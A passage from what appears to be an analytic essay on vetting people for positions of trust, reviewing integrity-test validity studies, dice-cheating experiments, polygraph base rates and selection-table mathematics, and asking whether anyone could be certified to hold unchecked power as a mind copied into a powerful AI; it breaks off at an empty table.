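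They then averaged 0.44 and 0.18, weighting each by its number of participants, and got 0.31. This is a compromise between two results that nobody has reconciled. Sackett and Neal Schmitt had earlier tried to reconcile them and failed, partly because neither of the teams that produced the results had published enough detail for others to check its work. Validity also varies across settings, with a standard deviation of 0.20, which implies that the true validity is below 0.05 in about one workplace in ten.

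In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) went on to consider how employers should combine selection methods given the new estimates. In *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, a commentary on that article, Schoen (2023) welcomed the lower figures but called it "a dubious practice" to use corrected validities for selection at all. He has a point about correcting for unreliable ratings, because the correction estimates how well a test would predict a perfect measure of performance, which no employer will ever have.

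### Theft that people admit and theft that employers detect

Counterproductive behaviour is a better criterion for honesty than job performance, but the results depend heavily on who reports it. These figures are all corrected for unreliable measurement of the behaviour, and those of Ones and colleagues for range restriction too:

| Criterion | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
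|---|---|---|
| Counterproductive behaviour that people admit to | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Counterproductive behaviour in other people's reports | 0.32 (with employee records) | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour in employee records | 0.32 (with other people's reports) | 0.15 |

Correcting for range restriction explains only a small part of the gap between the teams' results in the lower two rows. Without that correction, the 0.32 would fall to about 0.26, still roughly twice what Van Iddekinge and colleagues found. The rest of the gap must again come from which studies each team chose and how it coded them.

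The gap between admissions and other evidence matters more here because both teams found it. Admissions may exaggerate the tests' validity. An applicant who wants to look good will give flattering answers on the test and deny stealing on the second questionnaire, while someone who is frank on one will probably be frank on the other. The two questionnaires would then agree even if neither was a good measure of real theft. In some studies they had almost the same content. Ones and colleagues calculated a corrected correlation of 0.99 between employees' scores on overt tests and their admissions of various kinds of misconduct. No questionnaire predicts behaviour that well, so these studies probably measured how willing people were to admit misconduct on both questionnaires.

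The other explanation is that employers' evidence makes the tests look worse than they are, because most thieves are never caught. Suppose that a share *p* of employees steal, that the employer catches a share *q* of them at random and accuses nobody falsely, and that the test correlates with actual theft at *r*. Its correlation with detected theft will be

*r* × √[*q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pq*)].

If 20 percent of employees steal and the employer catches a tenth of them, a true correlation of 0.42 shrinks to 0.12. Undetected theft could therefore explain the whole gap that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found. But the gap could also arise because people who answer the test frankly are also franker about their misconduct, and we can't tell from its size alone which explanation is right. Ones and colleagues cite research on young offenders in which what people admitted correlated with what they had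 done at about 0.50, so admissions give some information about actual behavior but are far from accurate.

The studies most relevant to an employer choosing among applicants tested people before hiring and later measured their misconduct using evidence other than their own admissions. In these studies, Ones and colleagues found that overt tests predicted broad misconduct with a validity of 0.39 and personality-based tests with a validity of 0.29. For theft alone, the validity of overt tests fell to 0.13. They suggest that the theft records may have been less reliable than they assumed, but even a very low reliability of 0.30 would raise the figure only to 0.20. They had no comparable estimate for personality-based tests.

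That is a disappointing result for tests that consist mostly of questions about stealing. It suggests that they measure a general tendency to be a difficult or careless employee, which includes theft. A shop owner may be quite happy with such a test, since lateness and broken stock also cost money, but the name "integrity test" implies a measure of honesty in particular.

### Applicants who want the job

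Applicants have a reason to give flattering answers, particularly on an overt test, which asks directly about attitudes to theft. Ones and colleagues concluded that this distortion, to the extent that it exists, "does not seem to destroy" the validity of the tests. Their main evidence was that the tests predicted supervisors' ratings at least as well among applicants as among employees, who had less incentive to exaggerate. In predictive studies, the validity was 0.41 for applicants and 0.26 for employees.

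Other results from Ones and colleagues do show signs of distortion. Overt tests correlated with admissions of misconduct at 0.99 among employees but only 0.46 among applicants, and they think this is because applicants are less willing to admit misconduct. Harris and colleagues nevertheless list resistance to faking as a strength of integrity tests, and say Van Iddekinge and colleagues presented these strengths incompletely.

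None of these correlations can show how much exaggeration raises scores. If every applicant's score rose by ten points, the correlation with later conduct would stay the same, and the employer could raise the pass mark by ten. An experimenter could measure the rise by giving people the test twice, once asking them to answer honestly and once asking them to answer as if a job depended on it. But this would measure how much people can exaggerate, and real applicants may exaggerate less.

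Faking does more harm if some people do it and others don't, and the harm is greatest among the highest scorers. For example, 1,000 applicants might average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, if they all answered honestly, but 200 of them, who are otherwise no different from the rest, each gain ten points by exaggerating. If the employer rejects everyone below 45, about 25% of those who pass are exaggerators, only slightly more than the 20% among all applicants. If it accepts only people above 70, 32 of the roughly 50 who pass are exaggerators. A test can therefore be useful for rejecting the worst applicants but misleading for finding the best one, because the highest scorer may be the person who lied most skilfully.

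### Honesty-Humility

Psychologists have also tried to measure honesty as a personality trait. The HEXACO model adds a sixth trait, Honesty-Humility, to a modified version of the Big Five. This trait is a tendency to be genuine and fair with others, and it has four facets: sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty.

Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model*, pooled 29 studies of the HEXACO personality traits and workplace deviance, another name for counterproductive work behaviour. Honesty-Humility correlated with deviance at −0.35, or −0.42 after correction for unreliable measurement, so people who scored higher on it reported less misconduct. The correlation for Conscientiousness was almost as strong, at −0.39. The fairness facet, a tendency to avoid fraud, had the strongest correlation, at −0.52. It explained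 19 percent of the variation in deviance, while all six broad traits together explained 24 percent.

Deviance in these studies was also a questionnaire score, so these figures should be compared with the 0.42 that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found for self-reports, rather than with the other figures for integrity tests, most of which look worse. The questions about fairness are also close in meaning to the behaviour they are meant to predict. Someone who says that he would never cheat for money and that he has never stolen from his employer has given much the same answer twice. Pletzer and colleagues found that the correlations for Honesty-Humility and fairness were weaker when people answered the two questionnaires at different times. Only one of the 29 samples, with 260 people, is labelled as job applicants.

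Among the facets, greed avoidance correlated with deviance at only −0.25 and modesty at −0.30. An employer who wanted to reduce lateness and pilfering could ignore both and measure fairness. But someone filling a position of great power might care most about whether the candidate wants wealth and thinks himself superior to others. Researchers who refine a scale to best predict petty misconduct could therefore remove the questions that matter for such a post.

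### Dice rolls in India and Denmark

Researchers can test people's honesty by giving them a chance to cheat, instead of asking whether they are honest. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 university students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times and write down the results. The students knew that no one else could see their rolls. They earned half a rupee for each point they reported, from 21 rupees for all ones to 126 for all sixes.

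A single reported six doesn't show that someone cheated, since an honest person may roll one. But 42 honest rolls add up to 147 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so only one honest person in a hundred should reach about 173. Of the students, 34 percent reported at least that many. The average report was 168 points, so students typically gained around 10 rupees, or a quarter of a US dollar, by cheating.

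The task gives each person a score, but the score cannot identify people who cheat a little. Someone who rolls seven ones and reports four of them as sixes gains 20 points. Their total will usually be about 167, below the level that only one honest person in a hundred exceeds. An employer that rejected everyone above that level would miss most people who cheat this much and still reject a few honest applicants who were lucky.

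Hanna and Wang also gave the task to 165 government nurses, paying them in sweets because they could not pay public employees in cash. Their criterion was attendance, which inspectors in an earlier project had recorded during surprise visits to the nurses' health centres over more than two years. This criterion is unusually good because the inspectors checked everyone and did not rely on complaints or confessions, so it largely avoids the problem of undetected misconduct. Nurses who reported more points than the median were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent. As a check, Hanna and Wang compared each nurse's dice score with the attendance of the doctor at the same centre and found no relation.

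This is some of the best evidence that small, private acts of dishonesty go with real misconduct at work, but the relation between the exact dice score and attendance was significant only at the 10 percent level. The inspections also came before the dice task, so the study shows that nurses with more past absences cheated more, not that cheating predicts later absence. That could reflect a stable trait, but years of getting away with absence may also have made some nurses more willing to cheat.

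Direct questions did worse. Attitudes to bribery and promotion were unrelated to the nurses' attendance. Students who expected more of their classmates to cheat in an exam did not report higher dice scores. This is evidence against the idea behind many overt questions, that dishonest people think everyone else is dishonest too. Hanna and Wang suggest that people can manipulate their answers to explicit questions more easily. They recommend that governments look at more than ability when recruiting, provided the measures are hard to game. The dice task might not work in recruitment, because the students cheated to earn more money, but applicants who knew that high numbers could keep them from being hired would report ordinary ones.

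Students who reported more points than the median were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang explain how this could happen with a simple model. A person will apply for a government job if

*k* + *g*(*P*, *C*) > *f*(*A*),

where *k* is the government wage, *f*(*A*) is what someone of ability *A* would earn in a private firm, and *g*(*P*, *C*) is what the person gains from the government job besides the wage. That gain grows with *P*, the wish to serve the public, and with *C*, the willingness to take bribes or skip work. A very able person gives up a high private wage to join the government, so she must expect to get a lot out of serving or a lot out of cheating. An entrance examination that selects only for ability could therefore bring in more of both types.

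The data did not support this last worry, since the link between cheating and wanting a government job was no stronger among able students. But they suggested that the chance to cheat attracted students to government more than the chance to serve. When Hanna and Wang gave students 50 rupees to divide between themselves and a charity, those who kept more were more likely to want a government job. The published version of the study reached the same main conclusions (Hanna and Wang 2017).

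Wang cautioned in an email to The Harvard Crimson that the results do not necessarily apply outside India (*Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service*, 2013). Her caution was justified, since *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, by Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), found that more honest Danes strongly preferred public service. According to CPH Post's *Finance sector attracts dishonest students, study finds* (2019), participants guessed a die roll and reported their guesses only after seeing the result. Anyone could falsely claim a correct guess and take the money, but an honest group should be right only about one time in six.

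The same model can explain both results. Public employees in Denmark, which Barfort and colleagues call the world's least corrupt country, have little to gain from dishonesty, so *C* adds almost nothing to the value of the job. Barfort and colleagues found that dishonest people cared more about money and chose better-paid private work. If this explanation is right, the more a post's holder can gain from dishonesty, the more the post attracts dishonest people, and selectors must find the honest candidates in a worse pool. A post with enormous power and nobody to check its holder would be particularly attractive to dishonest people.

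### Petty theft and grave betrayal

Small and large abuses of trust are somewhat connected. A cashier who takes ten dollars when nobody is looking has shown that she will break a trust for a small gain, which is a good reason not to give her access to the vault. Her theft is better evidence against her than an answer on a questionnaire.

A clean record is much less informative. Most people can resist stealing ten dollars because they have more to lose than to gain, and this is just as true of someone who would betray an employer for ten million. A person with large ambitions has every reason to avoid petty theft. Few of the spies Herbig studied had been financially irresponsible.

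If Ones and colleagues are right that integrity tests mainly measure conscientiousness, the tests are closer to measuring reliability than trustworthiness. A punctual officer who would carry out a criminal order would probably outscore a careless one who would never take a bribe. Conscientiousness could even make a grave betrayal more likely to succeed. Pilfering and absence are often impulsive, but selling secrets for years without being caught takes patience, planning and attention to detail.

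Honesty may also depend on who the victim is. Hanna and Wang had their students play a second game, in which a player could earn more by sending a false message to another student. Thirty percent lied in all three rounds. These students reported somewhat higher dice scores, but the relation was not statistically significant, and lying in the message game did not predict who wanted a government job. Hanna and Wang suggest that cheating a researcher may differ from cheating a fellow student, or that the students lied less freely when the staff could see their choices. If two small lies told within the same hour are only loosely related, a small lie is probably a poor predictor of a betrayal years later, when the person has far more to gain and would harm different people.

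One result that looks more encouraging for positions of trust is that Ones and colleagues found integrity tests predicted counterproductive behaviour better in highly complex jobs (a validity of 0.68) than in simple ones (0.43). They had expected the reverse, because clever people might hide their misconduct better. They speculate that people in complex jobs have less supervision and so more chances to misbehave. But the 0.68 figure is based on 21 coefficients and 2,246 people, and it mixes admissions with other evidence. The misconduct was also ordinary, such as theft, lateness and absence, and a person with great power over others could do far worse without doing any of these.

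## Why rare betrayals are hard to predict

Spies and saboteurs are much rarer than cashiers who steal, so even a fairly accurate test for them will flag mostly innocent people. How much this matters depends on whether the screeners want to catch every traitor in a workforce or find one person they can trust.

### From counts to Bayes' rule

Suppose a shop tests 1,000 cashiers, 20 of whom will steal. The test flags 80 percent of thieves and 16 percent of honest people, so it flags 16 thieves and about 157 honest cashiers. A flagged cashier's chance of being a thief therefore rises from 2 percent to only 9 percent (16 out of 173). The other four thieves are among the 827 people who pass, so a cashier who passes has a 0.5 percent chance of being one.

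In general, if a share *p* of the group is guilty, and the test flags a share *s* of the guilty and a share *f* of the innocent, then

P(guilty, if flagged) = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

P(guilty, if passed) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

These are two cases of Bayes' rule, which is simpler when written in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of guilt by *s*/*f*, which is 5 for this test, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which is about 0.24. The result therefore depends on the odds before the test as well as on the test itself. A detective who thinks a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent would reach odds of five to one after a flag. An employer who expects one spy per thousand staff would reach odds of about one to 200.

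Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, applied this reasoning to psychological tests and argued that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone. The shop's test fails by that standard. It judges 839 of the 1,000 cashiers correctly, but a manager who trusted everybody would judge 980 correctly.

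Counting correct decisions gives the two kinds of error equal weight, but they are seldom equally bad. The shop turns away about ten honest applicants for each thief it catches, so the test is worth using if hiring a thief costs the shop more than ten times as much as turning away an honest applicant.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records changes in heart rate, breathing and similar processes while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using it to screen government employees. Its best-known table imagines 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who take the test with the pass mark set in one of two places. A strict threshold catches most of the spies, while a lenient one spares most of the loyal staff. The last two columns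 here follow from the council's counts:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 1 in 201 | 1 in 4,197 |
| Lenient | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | about 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,245 |

The lenient test classifies more than 99.5 percent of the employees correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. Declaring everybody loyal would be right for 99.9 percent. The strict test catches eight spies, but the agency must then investigate 1,606 people to find them, without further help from the polygraph, because all of them failed it.

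The National Research Council also calculated results for 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Depending on the threshold, 83 to 98 percent of those who failed the polygraph would be guilty. In the calculation for spies, at most about 5 percent of those who failed would be spies. The base rate affected the ratio of false alarms to correct detections far more than the threshold or the test's accuracy did. A detective's good experience with the polygraph is therefore no reason to expect it to work on a whole workforce.

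Nobody knows the base rate of spies. The council mentions one major spy caught at the FBI among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if nine others escaped detection, the rate would be one in 10,000. At that rate, a strict test would flag about 2,000 loyal agents for each spy.

Lies about lesser matters are more common than spying, and this is the best argument for using the polygraph on job applicants. If a fifth of applicants lied about past drug use, 56 percent of those who failed the strict test would be liars. *Pre-Employment Polygraph Screening* (2009), published in the polygraph examiners' journal, rightly notes that no screening test is perfect. But an agency that wants to find future spies must also show that lying about drugs predicts spying, and the council considered that inference doubtful.

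### How good the accuracy studies were

The table assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar has a 90% chance of giving a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen truthful person. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The National Research Council found slightly lower medians of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data and 0.89 in seven sets from real cases. The council thought that both medians were probably too high and that accuracy in screening would be lower still.

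In a typical laboratory study, students or recruits committed a mock crime and lied about it, with little at stake. Half of the samples had 48 people or fewer. At thresholds where about 10 percent of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent, and the council could not explain the variation. Newer studies did not show better accuracy than older ones.

Real cases have higher stakes, but researchers often don't know who was lying. They mostly relied on confessions to find out, and a suspect who fails a polygraph may confess because he failed. A guilty suspect who passes may never confess, so his case drops out of the study and the test looks more accurate than it is. Examiners also often knew the evidence before the test, and may have treated people they thought guilty differently.

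Almost none of this research concerned screening. All 57 studies in the council's accuracy estimate involved specific incidents, though four also included general questions like those asked in screening. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but "Have you ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person?" may not. A conscientious analyst might truthfully answer no and still feel guilty about something she once let slip to her husband. Fear of not being believed can also produce the same physical reactions as lying, and there is some evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups react this way. The council also worried that a well-prepared spy could defeat the test. This would be the worst kind of failure because spies have a strong reason to prepare.

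Most of the relevant polygraph studies fell below the standard that American science agencies usually require for funding, and the National Research Council called the overall evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees, though it accepted that the test might deter some spies and get other people to admit things. These benefits depend on people believing that the polygraph works, so an agency has some reason to let its staff overrate the test. But its managers may overrate it too and neglect other checks.

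### How US agencies use the polygraph now

In 2006 and 2007, the Department of Energy cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Other agencies continued to rely on polygraphs, and ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020) lets agency heads decide whether to use them in security vetting. The basic examination covers spying, sabotage, terrorism, leaks and unreported foreign contacts, and an expanded version adds crime, drugs and lies on security forms. People must sign a consent form, but refusing without a good reason can count against them.

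Agencies may not refuse or revoke a clearance just because an examiner thinks the polygraph charts show deception. ClearanceJobs' *ODNI must clarify polygraph policy* (2018) traces this rule to the 2017 clearance guidelines. The rule roughly matches the council's recommendation that a failed test should lead at most to further investigation. Practice seems to be looser. In Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, a former CIA officer who oversaw vetting writes that agencies have halted clearances after strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even when nobody ever documented disqualifying conduct. An applicant whose clearance is never finished doesn't get the job, even without a formal refusal.

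A 2026 vacancy notice from CBP, the US customs and border agency, requires applicants to take a polygraph and get "favorable results" to continue, though the agency may waive this for some veterans. FBI staff normally have to pass a polygraph before they can see the most sensitive secrets. ProPublica's *Patel waived FBI's polygraph security screening for Bongino* (2025) cites officials who said that the director had exempted three senior appointees, including his deputy, Dan Bongino, who received the President's Daily Brief. The FBI denied that any of them had failed a polygraph and called the article inaccurate.

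The Trump administration has also used polygraphs widely to look for people who talk to reporters. Taylor, Hesson and colleagues reported in *With polygraphs and probes, Trump administration chases even minor leaks* that in 2025 managers at the Department of Homeland Security told employees they could be fired for refusing a polygraph. One employee resigned for fear of a false accusation. Swan, Entous and Haberman reported in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that investigators tested about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff in the summer of 2026 over leaks about munitions shortages. Two sources told CBS News that no one had failed the questions about leaking, according to *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*.

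That result is weaker evidence of the officers' innocence than it seems. If one of the 50 was a leaker, the base rate was 2 percent, the same as among the cashiers. With the council's strict threshold, about eight of the other 49 should have failed. Since nobody did, the examiners probably used a lenient threshold or questioned people about odd reactions until they were satisfied. With the lenient threshold, a leaker would have had a four in five chance of passing.

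### A selector who needs only one person

Someone filling a single post from 10,000 candidates can tolerate far more false positives than an agency that wants to keep its loyal staff. The strict test wrongly rejects 1,598 loyal candidates, but 8,392 others pass, along with two spies. Although nearly everyone the test rejects is loyal, picking at random from those who pass cuts the risk of choosing a spy by about three quarters, from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,200.

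The selector can also set a stricter threshold than any employer could tolerate. If the accuracy index is 0.90 and suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for spies and loyal people, a threshold that fails half of the loyal candidates would pass only 3.5 percent of spies. The risk that a candidate who passes is a spy would then be about one in 14,000. With an index of 0.80, which may be more realistic, it would be about one in 4,300.

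This is a serious argument for screening. It is rather harsh on rejected candidates, but losing a chance at a post that only one person can have is a small harm compared with losing a career over a false suspicion. The argument fails only if the test is useless or misleading for the candidates who matter.

### The Taylor-Russell tables

Psychologists have known since the 1930s that a weak test becomes more useful when the selector can turn away most applicants. Taylor and Russell (1939) argued in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* that their colleagues were too pessimistic about such tests. By a common index of efficiency, 1 − √(1 − *r*²), a test with a validity (*r*) of 0.50 is only 13 percent efficient. But if half of a firm's present staff are satisfactory and it uses that test to hire only the top 30 percent of applicants, 74 percent of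 its recruits will be satisfactory, or 84 percent if it hires only the top tenth.

Their tables need three numbers: the validity, the share of people who would be satisfactory without the test, and the share of applicants whom the employer hires. Taylor and Russell assume that test scores and later performance jointly follow a bell curve, and count how much of it lies above both the pass mark and the line for satisfactory performance. These are some of their results for a validity of 0.30:

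| Satisfactory without the test | Satisfactory if the employer hires the top half | Satisfactory if the employer hires the top 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 74% |
| 20% | 27% | 41% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% |
| 5% | 7% | 14% |

The top row gives the most reason for optimism. In the bottom row, the test almost triples the share of satisfactory people, but 86 percent of those hired are still unsatisfactory. A test like this is therefore much more likely to find someone fit to hold extreme power if such people are common. If most people would behave decently, the selector only has to avoid the bad ones, but if only one person in twenty would, the selector has to find a rare good one with a weak test and will probably fail.

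The tables also classify each person as either satisfactory or not. A later table, reproduced in O'Reilly's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score*, instead gives the average performance of the people selected. This equals their average test score multiplied by the validity, with performance and test scores both measured in standard deviations from the mean. If the top 5 percent are selected and the validity is 0.30, their average performance is 0.30 × 2.06, or 0.62 standard deviations above the mean.

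### The best of 10,000

Taylor and Russell's tables stop at the top 5 percent, but a selector can use the same model to choose one person from 10,000. The highest of 10,000 scores drawn from a bell curve averages about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores have validity *r*, people with that score have an average true standing 3.85*r* standard deviations above the mean, and their true standings vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

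With a validity of 0.30, the top scorer's expected standing is 1.16 standard deviations above the average candidate, better than about 88 percent of the pool. His actual standing varies around that value with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.954. There is an 11 percent chance that he is below average, which would put him more than 1.16/0.954, or 1.21, spreads below his expected standing. To be in the worst 1 percent of candidates, he would have to be at least 2.33 standard deviations below average. That is (1.16 + 2.33)/0.954, or 3.65, spreads below his expected standing, and the chance of it is about 0.013 percent.

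The 0.30 is close to the compromise estimate that Sackett and colleagues reached for integrity tests and job performance. The other two values are the estimates by Van Iddekinge and colleagues for misconduct in employers' records (0.15) and misconduct that people admit to (0.42).

| Validity | Expected true standing of the top scorer | Chance of being below average | Chance of being in the worst 1% | Chance of being in the best 1% |
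|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% (1 in 100) | 1% |
| 0.15 | 0.58 | 28% | 0.17% (1 in 600) | 4% |
| 0.30 | 1.16 | 11% | 0.013% (1 in 7,600) | 11% |
| 0.42 | 1.62 | 4% | 0.0007% (1 in 140,000) | 22% |

The model's results favor screening more than most people would probably expect. Even the weakest of these tests makes a very bad choice six times less likely than drawing lots does, and a test with a validity of 0.30 makes it 76 times less likely. The results are much less encouraging for finding somebody exceptional. With a validity of 0.30, the top scorer has an 11 percent chance of being among the best 100 of the 10,000.

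Most of the benefit of choosing from a large pool comes from the first 100 candidates. The best scorer among 100 people is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on the screen, has an expected standing of 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, and has a one in 1,600 chance of being in the worst 1 percent. Screening 10,000 people instead raises the expected standing by only 0.4 standard deviations.

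### Where the model breaks

All these figures compare the top scorer with the other candidates, not with the general public. If the post attracts people who want to abuse it, as the research in India suggests can happen, the candidates may be worse on average than the public. If their average is one standard deviation below the public's and they vary as much as the public does, a candidate 1.16 standard deviations above the pool's average is only 0.16 standard deviations above the public's.

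A larger difficulty is that the validities measure how well tests predict lateness, petty theft and supervisors' ratings, while the selector cares about the abuse of great power. Nobody has measured how strongly ordinary misconduct correlates with grave abuse, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, and the test predicts grave abuse only by predicting ordinary misconduct. A validity of 0.30 for ordinary misconduct then becomes 0.15 for grave abuse, because the two correlations multiply. The risk of choosing someone from the worst 1 percent rises from one in 7,600 to one in 600.

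The model also ranks candidates on a single scale from worst to best. If trustworthiness consists of several separate qualities, such as honesty about money, resistance to flattery and indifference to status, a high score on one may be weak evidence of the rest. With five independent qualities, a candidate who is certainly sound on one has only a 66 percent chance of avoiding the worst tenth on all of the other four.

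The tiny risks in the table also depend on the thin tails of the bell curve. Suppose instead that the part of a person's conduct that the test misses follows a curve with the same standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom). At a validity of 0.30, the top scorer's chance of being below average then falls from 11 to about 6 percent, but the chance of being in the worst 1 percent rises about 25-fold, to about one in 300. A validity study of ordinary size could not show which curve is right, because researchers measure validity mostly on ordinary employees, whose conduct is somewhere in the middle, and their data contain almost no information about the extremes.

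### When the most dangerous candidates fake best

A test is less useful when ordinary applicants exaggerate, but it still has some value. It loses much more of its value if the people who would abuse power most are also the best at giving the answers selectors want. Those people have the strongest motive to win the post, and a skilled manipulator may be good at guessing what an examiner hopes to hear.

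Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is dangerous, with a true standing four standard deviations below average. The test still has a validity of 0.30 for everyone else. If the dangerous candidates' scores average *d* standard deviations above other people's and vary just as much, then by Bayes' rule a score of *x* multiplies the odds that a candidate is dangerous by exp(*dx* − *d*²/2). At a score of 3.85, the multiplier is about 28 if *d* is 1 and about 300 if *d* is 2.

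| | Expected true standing of the top scorer | Chance of being below average | Chance of being in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous fakers | 1.16 | 11% | 0.013% |
| Dangerous candidates score 1 standard deviation higher | 1.01 | 14% | 2.8% |
| Dangerous candidates score 2 standard deviations higher | 0.0 | 32% | 23% |

With moderate faking, the top scorer is still probably a better person than most, so the first two conclusions still hold. The reassurance about the worst case no longer holds, because the risk has grown about 200-fold and now exceeds the risk of choosing at random. With stronger faking, all three conclusions are wrong. The top scorer is on average no better than a random candidate and has nearly a one in four chance of being dangerous. Having more candidates makes this worse, because a higher top score is stronger evidence of faking.

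The strict threshold stops working too. If dangerous candidates score two standard deviations higher than the others and the selector rejects the lower half of the pool, nearly all of the dangerous candidates pass but only about half of the others do, so the proportion of dangerous people in the remaining pool almost doubles.

A validity study would not reveal that a test favours dangerous candidates. If one person in 1,000 is dangerous and scores two standard deviations too high, the correlation across the whole pool drops only from 0.30 to about 0.29. A test publisher could report that result honestly, and independent researchers could confirm it, without anyone detecting the problem.

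A selector who suspected this could avoid the highest scorers and choose someone with an average score. In the last case, that person's risk of being dangerous is about one in 7,400. This would work until candidates learned of it and began to aim for average scores.

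## What it would take to certify one person

Picking the best scorer from a large pool can improve the odds of choosing someone trustworthy, at least if the most dangerous candidates are not also the best fakers. Certifying someone is a much stronger claim, because it means finding, on evidence, that their chance of failure in a stated role is below a stated limit. To certify a candidate for copying into a powerful AI, a selector would have to state the role (control with no supervisor and no fixed term), the failure (any grave abuse of that control) and the limit (perhaps a 1 percent chance over the copy's whole existence), and then show that this particular candidate meets that limit.

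Four premises lead to the conclusion that nobody can do this at present:

1. A selection process can certify people only for roles like those in which researchers have shown that it predicts conduct.
2. Nobody has ever held a role that was both unchecked and irreversible on this scale, so there is no recorded conduct to validate a process against.
3. People in vetted jobs behaved well under supervision and the threat of removal.
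4. The stakes demand a failure rate lower than anyone could establish by observing people.

The first two premises rule out relying on a validated test, and the other two are reasons why the candidate's good record is not enough either.

### Which roles are alike

Passing a half-hour driving test qualifies someone to drive a car, but nobody treats it as evidence that they can fly a helicopter. Most cases are less obvious, and engineers who assess safety-critical software face them all the time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examine the argument that a new program will be safe because earlier programs built in the same way were safe. This argument can fail because the earlier programs are an unrepresentative sample of their kind, or because the new program is of a different kind. Collecting more data reduces only the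 first error.

Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar, if at all, automatic landing software is to fly-by-wire software, which sits between the pilot's controls and the aircraft's moving parts and can guard against some of the pilot's mistakes. They find no convincing way to measure the similarity. Even a single program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, because different users put different demands on it.

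There is also no measure of how similar two positions of trust are. A missile officer and a copied mind could both kill millions of people, but the officer acts on orders and the copied mind might have nobody to give it orders. The validity of integrity tests already varies a good deal between ordinary workplaces, which are surely more like each other than a shop job is like a post with nobody above it.

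The first premise is too strict as it stands, though. NASA could land the first people on the Moon, and engineers can build a bridge longer than any that exists, because they have well-tested theories about which differences from earlier cases matter and by how much. The premise should therefore allow certification for a new role if a theory of that quality connects it to the old ones. The copied mind still wouldn't qualify, because psychologists have no theory that predicts how a person's honesty will change when their power grows a millionfold. Their experiments on small increases in power have given conflicting results even about the direction of the change.

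### No conduct to compare with

Absolute rulers have probably come closest to holding such a post. Some kings and dictators could kill or rob almost any subject without a court stopping them. But they depended on soldiers, tax collectors and relatives, any of whom might desert or murder them, and they grew old and died. An American president needs other people to carry out an order for a nuclear attack, and leaves office after a few years. A copied mind that controlled its own machines might need none of these people and have no fixed term.

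Suppose historians decided that absolute rulers were similar enough and graded the conduct of several hundred of them. They would learn the base rate at which such people abuse power, but not whether any test can pick out the ones who don't, because nobody gave these rulers an integrity test before they took the throne. The base rate would also be hard to interpret. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* that a corrupt ruler may have been corrupted by power or may have sought power because he was already corrupt, and that it is difficult to tell which by observing people who hold power.

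The missing validity evidence would be very hard to collect later, because a single failure in this post could be irreversible. A validity study needs some people who failed and some who didn't. A shop can supply both because it can survive employee theft. Even if the first holder of this post behaved well for a century, researchers would have one success and no failures, so they couldn't calculate a validity coefficient.

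### Giving people power at random

One defense of ordinary vetting is that character doesn't depend on the job, so someone who was decent under supervision will be decent without it. Researchers can test this on a small scale by measuring people's honesty, giving power to some of them at random, and recording what they do with it. Because the power is assigned at random, the results aren't skewed by corrupt people seeking it. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of earlier research, calls the effects of power paradoxical because power usually makes people feel entitled but also frees them to express themselves. Whether power does harm may therefore depend on the person who has it.

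In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided, once and anonymously, how to divide money with followers who had no say. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. A leader with one follower could give up 10 points to give the follower 20, or take 50 more at a cost to the follower of 60. Some leaders could also take 150 more at a cost of 180. Others had three followers, who shared the same total loss. In every selfish option, followers lost more than the leader gained.

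In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later repeated this design with students at another European university. They appointed 177 leaders and analysed the choices of 149. The table gives the share of leaders who took a selfish option. The first row comes from Bendahan and colleagues' statistical model, and the second is calculated from the counts Giurge and colleagues published.

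| | 1 follower, 3 options | 3 followers, 3 options | 1 follower, 4 options | 3 followers, 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
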